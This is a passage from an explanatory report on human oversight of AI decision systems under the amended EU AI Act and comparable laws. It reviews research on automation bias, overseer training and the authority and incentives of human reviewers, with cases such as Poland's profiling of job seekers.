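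The municipality could make the fifth part informative by recording the caseload, the time per file and the rules for overriding a score. But the article requires only a description, so the municipality could write "a trained caseworker reviews every case" and mention none of these. It also doesn't have to report a catch rate or compare the caseworkers' decisions with and without the score. An assessment before first use couldn't include results from ordinary operation, but it could include a test on old files.

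The deployer must update the information if it considers that something has changed. It may also rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the provider. This saves work for a small municipality that uses the same product as its neighbours. But oversight differs between offices that use the same software, so a neighbour's assessment may describe caseworkers with twice as much time.

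After completing the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reduces the paperwork by allowing deployers to refer to or include relevant parts of an existing data protection impact assessment. It also requires the AI Office, the Commission's body for implementing the Act, to develop a questionnaire template that makes such references possible. The template will probably strongly influence what these assessments contain, since an office under time pressure will answer the questions on the form. A field for the minutes available per case would be easy to add.

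### When the duties begin, and for whom

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

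The rule for older systems may matter more than the delay. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems from before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes.

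The European Union states in recital 39, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that the exemption covers all units of the same type and model if at least one was lawfully on the market or in service before the cut-off. The exemption therefore does not depend on when an individual office buys its copy. The table applies this rule to invented cases.

| Deployer and system | When the high-risk duties apply |
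|---|---|
| Municipality using a fraud score first sold in 2028 | From first use |
| Municipality using a fraud score since 2025, with no significant design change | By 2 August 2030 |
| Private bank using a credit-scoring model since 2025, with no significant design change | No fixed date |
| Private bank buying the same unchanged model in 2029 | No fixed date, on the reading in recital 39 |
| Either bank, after a significant design change in 2029 | From the change |

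A private employer could use an old hiring system for years without Article 26 requiring it to train an overseer. A significant change in the system's design would end the exemption for older systems, but a change in how the employer uses it might not. An employer that halved the number of people who check rejections could make oversight much worse without changing the design. The exemption makes some sense for providers, who would otherwise have to rebuild finished products, but less for deployers, who can give their staff more time or authority without changing the software.

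The exemption also gives providers a reason to put new models on the market before December 2027 and to avoid significant changes afterwards. The strength of this incentive is hard to predict, because many AI systems need regular updates to remain useful and customers may ask for compliance even when the law does not require it.

*EU AI Act Readiness*, a National Law Review guide for corporate leaders, says that the underlying obligations have not changed. This is broadly right for Annex III systems, but machinery is an exception. The amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the Act's provisions, including Article 26, do not apply directly. By August 2028, the Commission must carry the design requirements and several provider duties over into the machinery rules, but not Article 26. A factory that uses high-risk AI as a safety component in a machine will therefore have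 to look to other law, such as workplace safety rules, for its oversight duties.

The amendment's new Article 4a makes one part of good oversight easier. It allows, but does not require, deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. The benefits office could use this to check whether wrong scores affect one ethnic group more than others. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

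A more general duty, in Article 4, has applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems since February 2025. As amended, it requires them to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

### Fines and the state of enforcement

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower figure. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a recruitment agency with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000. Authorities must consider circumstances including the number of people affected, whether the deployer acted intentionally or negligently, and the technical and organisational measures it had taken. Good records of training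 and staffing could therefore reduce a fine even if they did not prevent the failure.

The benefits office might face no fine, because each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined. Under a separate regime, the EDPS can fine EU institutions up to €750,000 for breaches other than prohibited practices.

The list of provisions subject to the €15 million limit does not include Article 27, which requires the impact assessment. The penalty for a bank that skipped the assessment would therefore depend on national law, since member states must lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act. An exception applies to certain systems that the AI Office supervises directly, including many in which the same company develops both the general-purpose model and the system. The AI Office can fine operators of these systems for breaches of provisions that are not on the list.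 But it supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group, so the exception does not cover ordinary customers.

Fines also require a working authority. Around the time of the amendment, Data Protection Report predicted that most member states would miss the 2 August 2026 deadline for setting up market surveillance authorities. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through these authorities, which can request them from the deployer. They cannot use this route where no authority exists yet.

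Guidance for deployers is incomplete too. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball) reports that on 19 May 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for determining whether a system is high-risk. The Commission announced that separate guidelines on providers' and deployers' obligations would follow. The amendment has since added Article 26 to the topics on which the Commission must issue guidelines, with particular attention to small businesses and local public authorities, but it set no specific deadline for this topic. Until the guidelines arrive, the safest course for the benefits office is to write down why it considers its caseworkers' training, authority and time sufficient, and to gather some evidence that they are.

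### How other laws approach the same problem

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, including to many automated decisions that the AI Act does not yet cover. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by law. Under the first two, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

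Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so involving a human decision-maker can take a case outside it. This gives organisations a reason to keep a person in the process even if she adds nothing. The Court of Justice limited this way of avoiding the article in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The benefits office should therefore not assume that the caseworker's signature takes a decision outside Article 22.

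The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with more permissive rules. Organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they inform people, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a purely formal signature does not count. This test is better than asking whether a human took part, but someone must still decide how much checking is meaningful.

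Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making takes a more graduated approach. It is a binding policy for federal departments, not a statute for businesses. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels, from minor and easily reversible effects at level I to severe and irreversible ones at level IV. Peer review by outside experts begins at level II. At level III, staff must complete training courses and a human must make the final decision. At level IV, staff must repeat the training periodically, and the department must be able to verify that they have completed it.

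Canadian departments get clearer instructions on training than European ones, which are told to provide "necessary" training. But the added detail is mostly about whether the training took place, not whether it worked. Peer review can find faults that caseworkers would never see, but an expert who examines the system before launch cannot observe how caseworkers will treat its outputs a year later.

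In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets rules for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them, provide suitable human oversight and offer affected people human review or an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using systems that do not, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Testing before deployment is an improvement on a descriptive assessment, provided that the test includes the people who will use the system.

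Colorado tried to regulate private companies as well. Its 2024 act on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, would have required deployers to run a risk management programme, complete impact assessments, review each system annually for discrimination and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 before any of these duties applied. The 2024 text is useful for comparing approaches, but a Colorado employer would need to check its details against the current statute before relying on them.

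| Law or policy | Training of overseers | Logs or records | Public registration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as necessary for the task | Logs for at least six months in most cases | Mainly for public authorities | Monitoring of the system, but no general duty to recheck decisions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified | No | Human intervention and a right to contest certain automated decisions |
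| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, automated decisions | Not specified | Not specified | No | Human intervention on request and a right to contest |
| Canada's directive | Yes, increasing with impact level | Documentation of decisions | Publication of the impact assessment | Peer review before use, monitoring and recourse |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact AI | Documentation of risk practices | Public inventory of uses, with exceptions | Monitoring and, where appropriate, human review or appeal |
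| Colorado's act, 2024 text | No separate duty | Impact assessments and related records for at least three years | Statement on the deployer's own website | Annual review and human appeal where feasible |

"Not specified" in the table refers only to the rules on automated decisions. Other parts of data protection law require organisations to demonstrate compliance, which they could hardly do without records or trained staff.

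None of these instruments sets a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch, and the more detailed requirements for training and testing often apply to the fewest organisations. Canada's directive and the American memorandum apply to federal bodies, so a private bank in Toronto or Ohio need not follow either when it decides how long a loan officer should spend checking a score.

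## Does training help people catch an AI system's errors?

Deployers have training duties under two articles of the AI Act. From December 2027, Article 26(2) will require the benefits office to assign overseers who have the necessary training. Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers every AI system an organisation uses, even a chatbot that only drafts letters. AI literacy is roughly the knowledge and skill people need to use AI sensibly and recognise what could go wrong.

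### From "ensure" to "support"

The original *EU AI Act* required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. Since July 2026 they need only take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Under a new sentence in the Act, they do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

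According to Mondaq (2026), the European Commission first proposed removing the duty and giving the task to itself and the member states, but the Parliament and the Council kept the duty in a weaker form. In recital 8 of the amending regulation, the European Union explains the change by citing stakeholders' reports that strict obligations did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and data indicating that they created extra work, particularly for smaller companies.

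The old wording, too, asked only for an organisation's best effort. But it set a standard of sufficient literacy, so an authority could have asked whether the caseworkers met it. Now the authority will probably have to ask what the office did and whether that suited its staff. This still constrains organisations somewhat, because both versions require them to consider people's existing knowledge and training, the context of use and the people on whom they use the system. For example, a half-hour video about chatbots would be hard to defend as training for staff who check benefit claimants' fraud scores.

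The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act, to recommend common objectives. The examples and objectives may make the duty more concrete. But neither version of Article 4 mentions catching errors, and a caseworker who can explain how a model learns from past cases may still be unable to tell which of its scores are wrong.

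### What overseers should learn

The EDPS's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out minimum content for training. Overseers should learn how the system works and where its limits are, and see a sample of cases in which it was wrong. They also need to know the procedures for accepting or rejecting an output, and the tools for correcting the system or taking back control.

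The EDPS also wants overseers to know the purpose of their task, including which mistakes do more harm. A wrongly flagged bank transaction annoys a customer, but a cancer missed in breast screening can be fatal. Where there is no clear right answer, the organisation has to supply criteria for a good decision. For example, a caseworker who must judge whether a claimant has cooperated "sufficiently" needs to know what counts as sufficient.

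The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, adds mandatory onboarding, exercises based on known failures, and lessons on ethics and automation bias. The EDPS does not intend it as a formal compliance test.

Such a programme combines at least four kinds of instruction, and the evidence for each is different.

| Kind of instruction | Example in the benefits office | How it might help |
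|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | A course on how AI systems learn and why they make mistakes | The caseworker expects less of the score |
| Warning | A notice that some fraud scores are wrong | She checks more files or overrides more scores |
| Knowledge of one system's failure patterns | A briefing that shared addresses, including shelters, often produce high scores | She knows which files to examine |
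| Practice on real failures | Old files with wrong scores, which she decides before hearing the right answer | She finds out which errors she misses |

Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect a bare warning and knowledge of failure patterns to have different effects. A bare warning doesn't show which scores are wrong, so it may only lower the caseworkers' threshold for overriding, as in the example of Overseer A. It can help more if it gets them to open the file, which gives them more evidence. Knowledge of failure patterns should more directly improve their ability to tell wrong scores from right ones, if the patterns are real and still current.

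### Twenty hours of AI literacy

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a study in which Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what large language models (LLMs, the technology behind ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

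The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Three assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

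| Measure | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the first difference is 8.3 to 19.7 points. These physicians were clearly still vulnerable to bad advice after the course, but the study cannot show whether the course made them less vulnerable, because both groups had taken it. Untrained physicians given the same flawed recommendations might have scored 60%, which would mean the course helped a great deal, or 73%, which would mean it did not help with this problem.

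The averages also understate the drop on the cases with flawed recommendations. Physicians in the flawed group still received correct recommendations for three cases. If they did as well on those as the other group did overall, their average on the three flawed cases must have been about 62%, some 23 points below the other group's average. This is a rough estimate, because a physician who noticed one error may have come to distrust correct advice as well. Physicians who never consulted ChatGPT did not see the errors, so the effect on those who did may be larger still.

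However, the wrong advice may not have caused the whole 23-point difference, because the physicians who received it also missed out on correct advice. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot separate the two effects. If these physicians would have scored 75% unaided, about 10 of the 23 points would be help they did not get and 13 would be harm from the wrong advice. If they would have scored 62% unaided, the wrong advice did no harm.

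Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise the related objection that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The same wrong recommendation might have misled a physician just as easily if it had come from a textbook or a colleague. In that case we would learn little from the trial about automation bias in particular, and a course about AI might address the wrong weakness. To test this, researchers have to show people the same error labelled as coming from different sources.

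### Does it matter that the mistake comes from an AI?

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well teachers in Greece corrected a wrong grade. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers took part. They all saw the same student work with a deliberately wrong grade, and were told that either another teacher or an AI system had given it. In the harsh version, the work was worth eight points but was graded five, and the screen showed everything the teachers needed to notice the error. In the lenient version, the grade was too high. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's revised grade was from the correct one.

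The label made no statistically detectable difference when the grade was too lenient, but when the grade was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger if teachers believed an AI had set the grade. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of this effect to the ability and responsibility that teachers ascribed to a strict algorithm. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers could randomly assign labels but not beliefs.

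The objection therefore holds for the lenient errors and largely holds for the harsh ones. With harsh grades, the gap under the human label was still about four fifths of the gap under the AI label (1 ÷ 1.22), so most of the failure to correct had nothing to do with AI. The remaining fifth still matters for the benefits office, because a harsh error there is a high fraud score for an honest claimant, which can stop their payments.

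Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, found that people followed a prediction no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This held in all three of their survey experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 citizens, 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants. In each experiment, the prediction conflicted with other evidence.

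Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe this as no evidence of automation bias, but they use the term to mean a preference for algorithmic advice over human advice. By that definition, a civil servant who accepts every wrong score is unbiased if she would also accept every wrong opinion from a colleague, though she would still be a poor overseer.

The two sets of results differ, perhaps because one concerned grades and the other concerned predictions about people, or because Goulas and colleagues separated harsh mistakes from lenient ones. Neither suggests that teaching people about the weaknesses of computers would be enough. The more useful habit is to compare every recommendation with the file, whether a person or a computer made the recommendation.

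### Education, confidence and a public scandal

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and education but lacked the training. Everyone identified a target in an invented military scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers could therefore detect both too much and too little trust in the advice.

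The cadets were less likely than the public to misplace their trust. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning closer to what its reliability justified. All cadets learn about human-machine teaming and responsible use of AI, so training is a plausible explanation.

Training is far from the only possible explanation for the difference, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. Cadets go through a selection process, military training and courses on warfighting, and they expect to use such systems in combat one day. The 236 participants were also volunteers, from a group of 529 cadets whom the course director had offered a tiny amount of course credit to take part. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Even if it did, their comparison could not separate the effect of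 the lessons on AI from that of the rest of a military education, which municipalities cannot offer their caseworkers.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that, in the teacher experiment, harsh AI grades went unchallenged most often among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. Both patterns are correlations, but they fit the idea that knowing the subject protects people better than being comfortable with the technology. If so, it may be a mistake for an office to choose its most enthusiastic AI users as overseers.

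The study of Dutch civil servants raises the possibility that a scandal can work as unplanned training. In the second of the three experiments, citizens were more inclined to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more aware of discrimination.

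That is quite plausible, but the researchers did not test civil servants before the scandal, so they had no baseline for comparison. Civil servants may always have been less inclined than ordinary citizens to follow stereotypes, or more careful to hide it in a survey. Awareness of discrimination also did not make them less willing to follow the algorithm's advice than a human expert's.

### What a warning can do

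Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested short messages in three experiments with random assignment. Participants judged from 60 images of tissue samples whether each patient had an invented disease, depending on whether dark or light cells predominated. All but one group had help from a fictitious AI system with a systematic bias. Participants then classified another 25 images without help, so the researchers could see whether they had picked up the system's bias.

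| Experiment | Groups (number of participants) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" (64), "80% correct" (52), no information (59) | Emphasising errors did more than emphasising accuracy to reduce reliance on wrong suggestions and adoption of the bias |
| 2 | General warning (100), no warning (98) | The warning reduced adoption of the bias |
| 3 | AI with warning (81), AI without warning (84), warning but no AI (78) | The warning gave some protection, but people with AI still made more errors than people without it |

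The first experiment suggests an easy improvement. People were more careful when told "20% wrong" than when told "80% correct", although both state the same fact. The benefits office could tell its caseworkers how many high scores turn out to be wrong instead of giving them the accuracy figure. However, the evidence on wording is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite work by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer recommendations after hearing either kind of figure, with no difference between the two.

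In the third experiment, people did worse with the biased AI than they would have done alone, even with a warning. Vicente and Matute made the system biased on purpose, so the result is little help in judging whether a good system is worth using. But it means an office can't make up for a bad system by putting a notice on the screen.

Someone who follows fewer wrong suggestions may be following fewer suggestions overall, including correct ones. A warning that helps people use a system with a 20% error rate could therefore do harm when the error rate is 1%.

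Warning people about an AI system's errors may lead them to look more closely before they decide. In a hiring experiment reported in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Beforehand, they received general information, information about possible system errors, or information about their own responsibility for the decision. Those told about system errors checked the recommendations more intensively.

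Information about responsibility, by contrast, did not get people to check more in this experiment, which the researchers had not expected. Organisations like to remind staff that the final decision is theirs, probably because the reminder costs nothing and may be useful if something goes wrong later.

Participants who checked intensively chose more suitable applicants. But this is a correlation, and conscientious people may be good at both checking and choosing. Participants who had heard about errors also rated their own decisions higher, which could be a problem if a course makes people more confident than their decisions justify.

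### Practising on the system's own failures

The EDPS cites research showing that direct exposure to a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. Direct exposure means experiencing a mistake, for example by nearly stopping an honest person's payments because of one, rather than only hearing that the system makes them. The best-known experiment on this, by Bahner and colleagues (2008), simulated process control, the work done in a plant's control room. People who had received wrong advice from an automated aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but this experience did not fully protect them from following a wrong recommendation. The experiment was also small, took place in a laboratory and used a much older kind of automation.

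Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An accurate system gives its overseers little practice at spotting errors. If a fraud score is wrong in one file in a hundred and a caseworker handles 30 files a day, she meets about three wrong scores every two weeks, and she may never learn that they were wrong. An afternoon of training on 20 known failures would show her as many wrong scores as about three months of normal work, and she would find out which scores were wrong.

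Such concentrated practice can also mislead her. If half of the training files have wrong scores, she may conclude that the system is hopeless. Vicente and Matute mention studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start relied on it less afterwards, and note that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to rely on it.

Rejecting correct output can be dangerous too. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In training, the benefits office should therefore include plenty of correct scores, tell caseworkers how rare errors are in live work, and count the correct scores they reject.

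Training can also become obsolete when a system's logic changes, as the EDPS warns in its checklist. Suppose caseworkers have learned that the score gives too much weight to shared addresses. The provider fixes this, but the new version gives too much weight to recent moves. The caseworkers would then be suspicious of the wrong files, and might do worse than newcomers who never learned the old pattern. An office that trains people on failure patterns needs its provider to tell it about every significant update, and needs to collect new examples afterwards.

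Some of the practice should take place without the system. The EDPS points to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the pilots could not respond effectively to system failures, partly because they relied on automation they did not understand well enough. In its checklist, it recommends periodically testing operators' decisions without the system's support. The benefits office could hide the score on a morning's files to see whether caseworkers can still assess a claim from the documents, which they also need to do to notice that a score is wrong.

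Organisations can keep staff in practice by planting test cases in their ordinary work. In airport security, for example, software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them.

### Reminders at the moment of decision

Training takes place weeks or months before most of the decisions it is meant to improve. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a later trial, with a design much like that of Qazi and colleagues, that tested help given closer to the time of the decision. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

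A randomly chosen group of physicians received two additional cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to give them realistic expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, both based on the average judgment of three LLMs from different families. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The 95% confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could have been trivial or substantial.

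All participants had again received training, so the trial measured what the cues added to it. It is unclear which cue made the difference. The traffic light seems more likely, because it distinguished good recommendations from bad ones, which a general accuracy figure cannot do. But the traffic light is itself an automated output. A physician who distrusts ChatGPT because three other models disagree with it may have become more critical, or may just be deferring to the traffic light instead.

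This may not matter in practice as long as the lights are usually right, but it would matter a lot if both models were wrong in the same cases. A second model that checks fraud scores against the same outdated tax register as the first would probably give a green light to the same wrong scores, and a caseworker who had learned to trust the light would be less likely to look at the payslips.

### How long it lasts, and what happens at work

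None of these experiments retested people months after a course, so the benefits office cannot use them to decide whether to repeat its training every quarter or every three years. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Vicente and Matute kept testing people after the AI's help had ended, but only on 25 more images, and they were measuring how long the system's bias persisted. If awareness after the scandal explains the Dutch civil servants' answers, it lasted at least until the survey, which followed soon afterwards.

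The effects of training may well fade. Once a caseworker is back at work with a mostly reliable system, habituation could cancel the benefit within months, even if she would still pass a written test on everything she learned.

The experiments in this section do not show that any training course has reduced wrong decisions in a real workplace. Physicians, teachers and civil servants took part, but they decided invented cases with no real consequences. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' own decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. The study suggests that such systems have a lasting influence on professionals, but it did not test whether training protects them.

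Practice on the system's own failures seems the best use of an organisation's training hours, because it is the only one of the four kinds of instruction that gives people both experience of the errors and feedback on whether they caught them. The direct experimental support for it is modest and concerns whether people check the system's output more than whether they decide correctly. A warning that states the actual error rate takes little time and has support from randomised experiments, at least for short tasks. General AI literacy courses help an organisation comply with Article 4 and may be useful for other purposes, but there is little reason to rely on them to help people catch errors. Megalokonomou, whose team is now developing oversight training for teachers, similarly argues that people need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail.

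The benefits office could test at little cost whether training helps its own caseworkers. It could train a randomly chosen half of them first, give both halves the same old files with known right answers, and repeat the test with new files six months later, before training the other half. With only twelve caseworkers, the result would be imprecise. If the six trained ones caught 9 of 20 wrong scores on average and the others caught 7, the total difference would be 12 catches, and one unusually sharp caseworker could account for most of it. Several municipalities with the same software could pool their results, provided they also counted the correct scores their caseworkers rejected.

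## Do reviewers have the authority, time and incentive to disagree?

A caseworker who has learned to recognise a wrong fraud score may still approve it. She may lack permission to override it, or have too many files to gather evidence against it. She may expect to get into trouble if she pays a claimant who turns out to be a fraudster, or know that her manager trusts the score more than her judgement. More training would not help, because she already knows the score is wrong.

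Gaube and colleagues distinguish an overseer's authority to intervene from how feasible it is to intervene, which depends on the effort, time and money required. An organisation can authorise overrides in its manual and still make them so slow or risky that hardly anyone attempts them.

The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because it could later prove right. A caseworker who overrides a correct score is solely responsible for the mistake, but if she follows a wrong one, the mistake looks like the software's. So she may accept a score she thinks is probably wrong, and this can be sensible from her point of view.

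Sometimes reviewers have no power. In 2020, the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European data protection guidelines as saying that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also have the authority to change the decision, but formal authority may not be enough, as Poland's profiling of job seekers shows.

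### Profiling job seekers in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, each with its own range of help. The shares in the table come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

| Profile | Who was in it | Share of job seekers | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work fairly quickly | 2–5% | A limited range, including money to start a business |
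| II | People who needed help but seemed promising | About two thirds | The widest range |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic disease or addiction | About 30% | Special programmes that job centres rarely ran |

*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) describes how the sorting worked. The program used 24 questions. It answered eight of them, such as age and education, from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. Each answer carried points, and the total determined the profile. To change the result, a counsellor had to type a justification into the system.

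According to early ministry figures, counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so if each counsellor had profiled all of them once, 0.58% would be between one and two changes per counsellor. A later figure is higher, but still below 4%.

One reason was that justifying a change took time and exposed the counsellor to scrutiny, while accepting the computer's result required no justification. The ministry could see every change, and the software displayed a green warning that it registered them all. The training materials also gave counsellors little encouragement to question the formula. They presented the override narrowly, as a way to change a profile when a job seeker's attitude did not seem to match his answers, which made it a defence against dishonest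 job seekers.

In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

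Too much trust in the computer is a less convincing explanation for why counsellors accepted its results. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted changes. Many counsellors probably accepted results they did not believe in. *How Context Matters* makes a similar argument about oversight research in general, which has concentrated on people's cognitive limits. It uses the Polish case to identify four other kinds of influence, related to policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology.

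Nobody compared job centres that had the warning or the heavy caseload with similar ones that did not, so the case doesn't show how much each reason mattered. There was also no agreed right profile for each person, so it is impossible to calculate what share of errors reviewers caught. Under the law, help was supposed to be appropriate to a person's needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula to put set proportions of people into each profile, at first aiming for 20%, 60% and 20%.

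The low override rate understates how much counsellors influenced the results. The list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score, which shut them out of most help. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), staff sometimes adjusted the profile to meet the job seeker's expectations.

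An underrated risk of making overrides difficult is that staff may change the system's inputs instead. A counsellor who disagrees with the computer can write a justification that the ministry may read, or she can choose a different answer in the questionnaire. The second option is quicker and safer for her, but it hides her disagreement and leaves a false answer in the record. A benefits office with a very low override rate should therefore check whether its caseworkers are changing the inputs.

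Organisations outside the job centres, rather than the reviewers inside them, brought about the end of the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. The national audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the system could use, and the government then abolished the profiling. Until then, job seekers could not appeal against their profile, so they depended heavily on a counsellor who had about five minutes for each of them.

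### When the employer prefers the wrong answer

The Polish counsellors had reasons to avoid conflict with their superiors. Overseers may also share their employer's goals, or at least act on them without being told to. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied this with about 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending.

According to the EDPS, some participants made decisions with an AI system's recommendations and others without. The researchers used two systems, only one of which they had designed to reduce bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests before fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or left them implicit.

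If overseers were good at filtering out discrimination, they should have rejected more of the unfair system's advice. They may not have noticed the difference, because bias against a group is hard to see in a single application. Or they may have noticed it but cared more about what the company wanted. The finding about company interests supports the second explanation but does not rule out the first. An employer would need to know which explanation is right, because figures on shortlisting rates by group could help people who hadn't noticed the bias but would do little for people who thought their manager wasn't paying them to be fair.

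The result is also a problem for an employer that buys a fairer system, because its staff may override fair recommendations as readily as unfair ones.

Targets make such problems worse. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, and Australia's Robodebt scheme had volume targets of this kind. Gaube and colleagues' worked example of oversight in hiring contains a milder version of the conflict. The hiring manager has to watch for wrong applicant scores, but he also has to finish quickly, and time-to-hire is one of the outcomes measured. Every score he questions makes him look worse on that measure. If the employer measures nothing that careful checking improves, his conscience is his only reason to check carefully.

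### What overseers have to answer for

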